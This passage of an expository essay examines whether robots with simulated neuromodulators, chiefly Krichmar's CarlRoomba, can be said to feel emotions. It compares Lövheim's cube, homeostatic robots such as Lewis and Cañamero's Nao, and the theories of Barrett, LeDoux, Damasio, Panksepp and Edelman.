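*In search of emotions* (Barrett, 2019) extends the objection to the word "emotion" itself. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who doubts that emotions are natural categories, was reviewing a later book by Adolphs and Anderson. She observed that most of their sentences about the neurobiology of emotion would still make sense if "bodily control" replaced "emotion". In her view, a scientist who shocks a fruit fly can find the circuit for fear only by first stipulating that shock causes fear and that fear causes withdrawal.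 Krichmar made the same kind of stipulation about light and walls. In most of his paper, "behaviour selection" could replace "anxious and curious behaviour" without weakening the account of how the robot works.

However, naming a variable after a brain chemical can lead to predictions. Nobody can give a rat a drug that blocks B, but once B is identified as serotonin, the model has to fit the results of decades of experiments with drugs, diets, genes and lesions. Krichmar also extends the model to people, comparing the robot with slow serotonin reuptake to people who have the short variant of a stretch of DNA that regulates the serotonin transporter gene. The studies he cites link variation in this DNA to social anxiety and to the amygdala's response to social threats.

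Calling one of CarlRoomba's simulated systems "serotonin" was useful as a hypothesis because it allowed the model to be tested against findings in animals and people, though many of the results went against it. Animals without the serotonin transporter were more anxious, as the robot's behaviour would suggest, but transporter-blocking drugs, serotonin depletion in rats and medial prefrontal lesions did not have the predicted effects. Lowering people's serotonin also did not make them more aggressive as a group, contrary to what the game-playing network of Asher and colleagues would suggest. None of these findings could have counted against a model whose systems were simply labelled A and B, but they do count against the label "serotonin".

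A chemical's name doesn't determine its role. Anderson and Adolphs mention experiments in which injecting lobsters with serotonin made them adopt a dominant posture, while octopamine, a relative of noradrenaline, produced a subordinate one. An engineer who modeled a robot on lobsters might well have made simulated serotonin increase its boldness.

The psychological labels yield fewer predictions than the chemical ones and are easier to apply loosely. With dopamine's time constant at 1, CarlRoomba kept following walls and looking for its dock. Krichmar calls this "withdrawn" and "anxious", but says it could also count as impulsive, because the robot persisted with the same behaviours. He relates it to variants of dopamine genes that make people worse at holding back or cancelling an action. The robot's persistence and the genetic effect both involve a failure to stop. But if following walls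 can be both cautious and impulsive, it is hard to say what behaviour would show that one of the labels was wrong.

Calling CarlRoomba "anxious" would be better justified if the label predicted the effects of drugs that relieve anxiety without acting mainly on serotonin. One such drug, diazepam, strengthens inhibition by GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. CarlRoomba's controller has inhibitory connections in several places. Krichmar could have strengthened those that best represent GABA to see whether the robot left the walls sooner, but he didn't do this in any of his seven versions.

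### Naming an emotion for every mixture

In 2012, the Swedish physician Hugo Lövheim proposed a model linking serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline to emotions. He treated the three chemicals as the axes of a cube. Each can be low or high, which gives eight corners, and he assigned one of the psychologist Silvan Tomkins's basic emotions to each.

| Emotion | Serotonin | Dopamine | Noradrenaline |
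|---|---|---|---|
| Shame or humiliation | Low | Low | Low |
| Distress or anguish | Low | Low | High |
| Fear or terror | Low | High | Low |
| Anger or rage | Low | High | High |
| Contempt or disgust | High | Low | Low |
| Surprise | High | Low | High |
| Enjoyment or joy | High | High | Low |
| Interest or excitement | High | High | High |

Lövheim's cube of emotion gives strange results for CarlRoomba. When the lights come on, simulated serotonin is high, dopamine is low and the acetylcholine/noradrenaline filter is open, so the robot should be surprised according to the cube. The filter closes after about three seconds, and the surprise should turn to contempt or disgust. Later, when serotonin has fallen and an object excites dopamine, the robot should be angry while the filter is open and terrified once it closes. Krichmar calls the first period "anxious" and the second "curious". Both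 schemes use the same chemicals, but the cube places fear at low serotonin, while Krichmar places anxiety at high serotonin.

Neither scheme has clearly better evidence. Lövheim's cube puts fear, distress, anger and shame at low serotonin, which fits the use of serotonin-raising drugs against anxiety better than CarlRoomba's scheme does. But the cube also predicts that a drug that lowered only dopamine would turn terror into humiliation, which sounds unlikely, and that one that raised only noradrenaline would turn joy into excitement.

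Fellous's account suggests why the cube may be too simple. The cube has one level of each chemical for the whole brain, but Fellous thought that where the chemicals act is part of the emotional state. In the amygdala alone, he describes noradrenaline, GABA, opioids and acetylcholine interacting to control how well an animal remembers a bad experience, and of these only noradrenaline is on the cube.

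The list of emotions is also open to dispute. LeDoux notes that basic emotion theorists list between five and seven emotions, under varying names. The best-known list, by the psychologist Paul Ekman, has six (fear, anger, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise), which would leave two of the cube's eight corners empty.

In the mid-2010s, Max Talanov, Jordi Vallverdú and colleagues used the cube as the basis of NEUCOGAR ("neuromodulating cognitive architecture"). They mapped the levels of the three chemicals to properties of an ordinary computer, such as processing power and memory use. They tested this by simulating dopamine's effects on the cortex, and reported that computing power increased and storage was redistributed.

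That result supports the link from simulated dopamine to the computer's use of resources. Interpreting a pattern of resource use as fear or joy still depends on Lövheim's labels. This interpretation does poorly on McDermott's test, because the computer is only allocating more processing power when a number called dopamine rises. Operating systems routinely make similar adjustments, and people don't usually describe them as emotions.

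### "Neurotic" robots in the news

Journalists can turn a cautious label into a much larger claim. In 2014 Business Insider India reported that scientists in Irvine were making robots more "neurotic" to help them make human-like decisions. According to the story, some robots showed signs of obsessive-compulsive disorder or feared open spaces. It also described the team manipulating the pleasure and pain centres of a laboratory rat. For the CarlRoomba paper, Krichmar ran no experiments on rats and took all his comparisons from other laboratories. He later reproduced the story on a lecture slide headed "It's called Neurorobotic not Neurotic".

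Some of the reporter's account has a basis in the researchers' own papers. Krichmar suggested in the abstract of his 2013 paper that such experiments could be informative about anxiety, autism, attention deficit disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The review by Chen and colleagues, which he co-wrote, describes a robot that becomes "comfortable" with its surroundings and then "curious", and the review doesn't put either word in quotation marks. Specialists can read these words as shorthand for routines and activity levels, but newspaper readers have no way to know that this is what they mean.

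Business Insider India wrote that the robot was so anxious it would never cross the room until it felt at ease. In the run Krichmar describes in most detail, the robot left the walls about 80 seconds after the lights went out, when its laser detected an object.

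## What the robots leave out

Whether CarlRoomba could feel at ease depends on what feeling requires, and researchers disagree about that. Some think feeling depends on regulating a living body, and others think it depends on learned concepts or on a brain that represents its own state. CarlRoomba has none of these, though other robots have parts of them.

### A body with something at stake

Light counts as dangerous for CarlRoomba only because Krichmar connected the light neuron to serotonin. The flash couldn't harm the robot. If he had connected the same neuron to dopamine, the robot would have been more likely to drive into the open when the lights came on, and been no worse off. The robot doesn't need its dock either. It looks for the dock when serotonin is high, whatever its battery level.

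The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio would consider this a serious gap. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) explains that he regards feelings as expressions of flourishing or distress in the body and mind. Distress starts with a threat to homeostasis, the regulation of internal conditions such as energy and temperature within limits the body can survive. The paper suggests that a low battery might be a robot's equivalent of hunger, and overheated motors its equivalent of being too hot. In both cases the robot will stop working if it does nothing.

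Researchers have given artificial agents needs of this kind since the 1990s. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes an early system by Gadanho and Hallam in which "hunger" increased when resources were lacking, "pain" when the agent collided with something and "restlessness" when it made no progress. Collisions also caused "fear", but less if the agent was hungry or restless. CarlRoomba's response to a bump varies too, but it does not depend on the condition of the robot's body.

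Lola Cañamero's group at the University of Hertfordshire combines needs with simulated hormones in its robots. In an early version, described in *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures*, hormone-like mechanisms adjusted how a robot chose between its needs. The group first used such a hormone to signal that things were going badly. In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) instead tested a "pleasure" hormone that signals improvement.

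Lewis and Cañamero put a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in an arena two metres square. It had to keep up its "energy" by reaching for red balls and its "hydration" by reaching for green ones. Each need had a deficit between 0 and 100, which rose by 0.4 a second and fell by 10 with each "bite" of the right ball. They counted the robot as dead if either deficit reached 100. Starting from deficits of 20, a robot that found nothing would last 3 minutes 20 seconds.

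The robot pursued whichever need had the higher motivation:

motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

The cue is the apparent size of the largest matching ball in view, or 0 if there is none. The multiplier α sets how much the sight of a ball adds to the need for it, and the hormone controls this multiplier:

α = 0.01 × hormone level

The program released hormone when a deficit started to fall, or fell faster than it had a moment earlier. A bite released about 16 units. The level then fell back towards 10, with the excess halving every 3.3 seconds.

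Suppose the robot has just taken a bite of food and now has a food deficit of 50 and a drink deficit of 60. It can see food, with an invented cue size of 1, but no drink. At the background hormone level, α would be 0.10 and the motivation to eat would be 55, so the robot would leave to look for drink. Just after the bite, α is 0.26 and the motivation to eat is 63, so the robot stays and takes another bite.

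In the second of three experiments, Lewis and Cañamero put the food at one end of the arena and the drink at the other, with a box in between to block the view. They compared the hormone with three fixed values of α, in ten runs each of up to six minutes. They also calculated the robot's discomfort, which reaches 100 at death:

discomfort = 100 − √((100 − food deficit) × (100 − drink deficit))

| Value of α | Deaths in 10 runs | Average discomfort |
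|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 65.7 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 52.8 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 50.6 |
| Set by the hormone | 5 | 61.9 |

With α at 0.10, the robot gave up on a ball too soon, so both deficits grew while it walked back and forth. With α at 0.60, it was the most comfortable on average but died more often than at 0.35. It kept attending to its smaller deficit while the larger one approached the limit.

The hormone did worse than two of the three fixed values of α, though Lewis and Cañamero hadn't tuned it. They value it because it can make a robot more persistent with the ball it is using without making it more easily distracted by balls it doesn't urgently need. Raising a fixed α generally increases both persistence and distractibility. The hormone rises only when the robot is already eating or drinking, so the robot was about as persistent as with α at 0.35, but as hard to distract as with α at 0.10.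 This is an advantage for a designer, though it didn't keep the robot alive here.

In the third experiment, drink was scarce and some robots got extra pleasure hormone either for eating or for drinking, whether or not they needed to. Four of ten robots died without the extra hormone, compared with one when it came from drinking and three when it came from eating. Ten runs are too few to conclude much from the deaths, but average discomfort fell in both cases, from 57.6 to 50.1 with extra pleasure from drinking and to 52.2 with extra pleasure from eating. Pleasure that did not depend on need still helped the robots manage their needs, which Lewis and Cañamero had not expected for the plentiful food.

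This robot has more at stake than CarlRoomba because its choices affect whether its variables stay within limits. But those variables exist only in software. The balls contained no energy, the researchers recharged the Nao's real battery between runs, and a robot that "died" was still physically able to walk.

Finnis, in *Homeostatic robot control using simple neuromodulatory techniques*, also used a simulated battery, but connected it directly to a neuromodulator, h:

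h = 1 − charge

activity = σ(bias + (1 + h) × Σ weight × input)

Here σ is an S-shaped function like the one in CarlRoomba's first equation. As the charge falls from full to empty, the modulator doubles the effect of every connection. Finnis trained one network to wander when h was 0 and to approach a light when h was 1, then ran it on a wheeled robot that gained simulated charge from a lamp. At the less efficient of two charging rates, the robot lasted an average of 927 seconds if it started facing the lit end of the arena and 117 seconds if it started facing the dark end.

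Finnis made light good for this robot by having it charge the battery. The robot would run down if it always avoided light, so approaching light is the right response. CarlRoomba's designer also chose to make light bad, but nothing about CarlRoomba's body makes retreating from light right or wrong.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio proposed making the risk physical by giving robots soft, vulnerable bodies and sensors that would register damage. Survival would be an overriding goal for such a robot, and they suggested that regulating its body might give it an equivalent of feelings. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) draws on this proposal to connect having a physical body with the capacity to care.

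Researchers disagree about whether the body has to be physical. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a report on a 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it is autonomous and exchanges signals with an environment. They suggest that mechanisms for sensing pain and pleasure could be a basis for artificial emotions. *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?* (2020) concludes that even Damasio's model of consciousness could, at least in theory, run entirely as a computer program.

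Having a real body at risk isn't enough for feeling. *Neurobiologically Inspired Self-Monitoring Systems* (Chiba and Krichmar, 2020) lists a computer that shuts down when its hardware gets too hot as a use of homeostatic control. The computer is protecting a real body from damage, but hardly anyone thinks it feels the heat. Damasio's model also requires a sense of oneself as wanting to exist, which neither the computer nor any of these robots has.

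### Events that mean something

CarlRoomba can't learn that something new is dangerous, as an animal can through fear conditioning. This ability would be easy to add in a crude form. Suppose an object always appears just before the flash, and a new connection from the object neuron to serotonin starts at 0. Each flash closes half the gap between this connection and the light's weight of 0.5. After three flashes the new connection is at 0.44. If we ignore feedback from the state neurons and set both tonic levels at 1, an object now has this effect:

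| | Serotonin activity | Dopamine activity | Favoured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before conditioning | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| After three flashes | 0.71 | 0.40 | Withdrawal |

The robot would then retreat from the object it previously explored. It would also need a way to remember the object until the flash came, since the event neurons keep no record.

Darwin VII was already conditioned in a similar way, with bad-tasting cubes. LeDoux would not take this as a sign of feeling, since he thinks defence circuits can learn and act without producing feelings. A CarlRoomba that could be conditioned would have a better defence circuit, but there would be no more reason to think it was afraid.

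Psychologists such as Richard Lazarus thought that emotion depends on appraisal, a judgement of what an event means for one's goals and whether one can cope with it. If the lights come on in a dark house, a burglar may be frightened and a lost guest relieved, because the same brightness means different things to them. CarlRoomba detects the brightness but does not appraise what it means.

The severity of a threat can also change an animal's response. Chiba and Krichmar cite evidence that serotonin neurons in the raphe nucleus suppress movement when the threat is low but trigger escape when it is high. CarlRoomba can't make this distinction because its light neuron is either on or off.

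Some robots perform a small part of appraisal. In Lewis and Cañamero's equation, the sight of food has no effect when the food deficit is 0 and a greater effect as the deficit grows. The same ball therefore matters more or less depending on what the robot needs. For Zou's robot, an apple matters only if the robot guesses that the user wants to eat. But the goal is the user's, and the robot loses only the time it takes to guess again if it is wrong. Neither robot assesses what caused an event or whether it can do anything about it.

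Barrett sets a higher standard for emotion. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes sense of signals from the body using concepts that people learn from experience and from one another. A pounding heart can be part of fear before an operation or excitement before a race. Someone with no concept of fear could still have a pounding heart and run away, but in Barrett's view would not be afraid.

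According to this theory, building a circuit for anxiety is a mistake. LeDoux summarises Barrett's case against such circuits. She argues, among other things, that older experiments that stimulated animals' brains electrically were imprecise, and that brain scans show similar areas active in different emotions. LeDoux rejects the argument from scans because their resolution is too low to show whether the underlying mechanisms are the same, but he agrees that the evidence for a dedicated circuit for each basic emotion is weak.

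To meet Barrett's standard, a robot would need rich signals from its own body, memories of many past situations, and a way to group those situations under a concept such as fear. Darwin VII learned to categorize cubes by sight and sound, but none of the robots learned to categorize its own states.

### A robot that represents its own state

If a robot had such a category and could apply it to itself, it would be taking the kind of step that turns a defensive state into a feeling, according to the theory that LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown published in 2017. In this theory, a first-order state represents something in the world or the body, and a higher-order state represents the first-order one. People consciously experience a first-order state only when their brain represents it with a higher-order state.

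According to Closer To Truth's *LeDoux's Higher-Order Theory of Emotional Consciousness*, LeDoux and Brown think the brain produces emotional feelings in fundamentally the same way as perceptual experiences, such as seeing red. In both cases, general cognitive networks in the cortex form the representations. An experience is emotional partly because the higher-order state includes the self.

A review of nerve stimulation, *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State*, uses the example of a snake to explain the 2021 version of LeDoux's account of fear. General knowledge lets you recognise the snake and classify it as dangerous, so you are aware of danger. Memories of your own life then make you aware that the snake could harm you. LeDoux counts only this last state as fear.

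The frontal layer is the part of CarlRoomba that looks most like a higher-order system. Krichmar says it exerts "cognitive control" over dopamine and serotonin by inhibiting them. If the frontal neurons monitor serotonin, perhaps they represent the robot as anxious.

The equations don't support this. The table compares a robot just after the flash with one after a long quiet spell. Serotonin reaches the state neurons only through the filter. In both cases, the filter is closed and the random term in those neurons is at its average value.

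| | Tonic serotonin | Serotonin activity | Activity of each "anxious" state neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the flash | 2.0 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| After a long quiet spell | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Serotonin activity is three times as high after the flash, but the activity of the frontal neurons changes by only 0.02. The random term alone can move their activity anywhere between about 0.14 and 0.55. So for most of the time in which Krichmar would call the robot anxious, its frontal layer carries almost no information about whether it is anxious.

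The link is closer when an event opens the filter, because strong serotonin then makes the "anxious" state neurons fire. But these neurons can select a routine and reduce serotonin without representing it. The frontal layer acts like a car's brake, which slows the wheels without indicating how fast they are turning. When Krichmar cut the layer's connection to serotonin, the robot lost a restraint on its behaviour, not a source of knowledge about itself.

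A programmer could easily make the robot monitor its own serotonin by adding a neuron that copies the tonic level and a rule that uses the copy to predict whether the robot will withdraw at the next bump. If the copy were wrong, the prediction would tend to fail, which is a fair sign that the neuron represents something. But few people would believe that these few lines of code had made the robot feel anxious.

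LeDoux could reply that his higher-order states involve much more than a copy. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of his book of that name, quotes him as saying that they depend on a mental model in working memory, kept active by loops between brain areas. CarlRoomba has a loop between serotonin and the state neurons, but no such model. The review also objects that if consciousness is only representing mental contents again, it is unclear why this should be anything more than ordinary thinking about one's own thinking. Another review, *The hatching of consciousness*, criticizes LeDoux for not engaging with long-standing criticisms of higher-order theories.

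Krichmar later addressed self-monitoring directly, in work with the neuroscientist Andrea Chiba that describes three levels of it. At the lowest level, reflexes and simple sensory processing respond to events immediately. The middle level regulates the body through homeostasis and allostasis, which means predicting what the body will need and adjusting in advance. The top level plans, directs attention and learns. Each level sends information to the others.

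Chiba and Krichmar place CarlRoomba at the middle level. The robot has no sensor or neuron for safety, only simulated serotonin that fades with time, so they overstate its abilities when they write that curiosity took over once it "sensed the environment was safe".

Another of their examples comes closer to self-representation. Cully and colleagues built a six-legged robot with a memory of possible ways to walk. When a leg was damaged, the robot detected the damage, compared other gaits in its self-model and chose the one it predicted would work best. This robot represents what its own body can do, and can be wrong about it. But it represents a set of gaits, not a state such as being threatened.

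Chiba and Krichmar note that some researchers see the monitoring of internal states as a step towards self-awareness. They do not claim this for their own design, and say they are not considering conscious experience. Their proposal would bring a robot nearer to what LeDoux and Brown require, since it combines information about the body with memory and prediction, but the robot would still need to represent itself as the one in danger.

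### Where feeling might come from

Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, did not think feeling needs so much cognition. He placed its origins in evolutionarily old circuits below the cortex, including parts of the brainstem. If he was right, an animal could feel fear without any idea of itself as afraid. The theories therefore differ on what the robots would need in order to feel.

| Theorists | Main source of feeling | What CarlRoomba has | Robot that comes closest |
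|---|---|---|---|
| LeDoux and Brown | Cortical networks that represent the self in an emotional state | A frontal layer that inhibits but doesn't represent | Cully's walker, which models its body but not its emotions |
| Panksepp | Old circuits below the cortex | Single neurons named after parts of such circuits | CarlRoomba, in outline only |
| Damasio | Regulation of a body, with a sense of self | No needs | Lewis and Cañamero's Nao, whose needs are simulated |

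A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* argues that LeDoux and Brown "go too far" in requiring an abstract representation of the self. It cites decades of Panksepp's work on similarities between the emotional circuits of all mammals. It defends the view that basic emotions are impulses to approach or avoid things and need only an implicit sense of self. On this view, thought can elaborate these emotions and change their intensity, but they are already pleasant or unpleasant before it does.

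The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. LeDoux relies on what people say they experienced, because people can respond to a threat they were not aware of seeing. An animal's defensive behaviour therefore doesn't show that it feels afraid. Panksepp's supporters think it would be strange if such similar circuits produced feelings in people but none in rats. In *Reconciling cognitive and affective neuroscience perspectives* (2017), Panksepp, Lane and colleagues set out to bring the two approaches together.

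Panksepp's view is the most favorable to CarlRoomba because it makes the missing self-representation less important. The robot has impulses to approach and avoid, and they come from neurons named after structures below the cortex. But the argument from similar circuits works for rats because their circuits closely resemble human ones in their cells, chemistry and connections to the body. One equation for all of the brain's serotonin neurons resembles the human circuits very little. Someone would also have to show that a simulation of such a circuit could feel, and the evidence from mammals can't settle that because it all comes from living brains.

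Krichmar himself has a view on how to build a conscious machine. He got it from Gerald Edelman, the Nobel laureate who directed The Neurosciences Institute, where Krichmar worked on the Darwin robots. Krichmar (2021), in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, reconstructs a meeting there in 2006 from a page of his notes. Edelman had until then thought that a conscious machine was either impossible or not worth building. At the meeting he said that the time had come, and listed ten steps:

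1. Reentrant architecture, in which groups of neurons exchange signals in both directions
2. A model of the thalamus and cortex, whose exchange of signals Edelman thought necessary for conscious thought
3. Value systems
4. Phenotype, meaning the robot's body and sensors
5. Motor control
6. Learning and memory that carry over to new tasks
7. Communication
8. Thought
9. Language
10. "Kindergarten", a course of teaching and experience

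CarlRoomba belongs to the third step. Krichmar says he chose to concentrate on value systems when he moved to Irvine in 2008, and that each step is "a career in itself". Edelman's idea of value was broader than the one used in CarlRoomba, since value could signal hunger as well as fear and reward.

Several of Edelman's other steps cover the same gaps as the theories of emotion. He wanted the robot to have a body of soft materials, as Man and Damasio did later, and a sense of its own position, which he believed would lead to a notion of self. He also wanted it to compare each movement with the result it expected. Prescott and colleagues' work on the basal ganglia supplies part of the fifth step, because Edelman singled out that region as important for both motor control and consciousness.

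Krichmar strongly believes this is the right route to machine consciousness. He also wrote in 2021 that nobody had adequately completed any of the steps, let alone combined them all in one system. His paper is a recollection, and he had to guess what Edelman meant by "thought". More importantly, the list gives components without showing that together they would produce experience. Someone who thinks feeling depends on living chemistry could accept that a machine had all ten and still doubt that it felt anything.

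Edelman proposed that a machine could give evidence of consciousness by accurately reporting its intentions and state to another machine, and eventually to a person. Such reports are better evidence in people than in robots. A programmer could make CarlRoomba display "I am anxious" whenever tonic serotonin rose above 1.5, and the message would be accurate about the serotonin level. To count as evidence of feeling, a report would at least have to come from something the robot had learned about itself rather than a sentence its designer had written.
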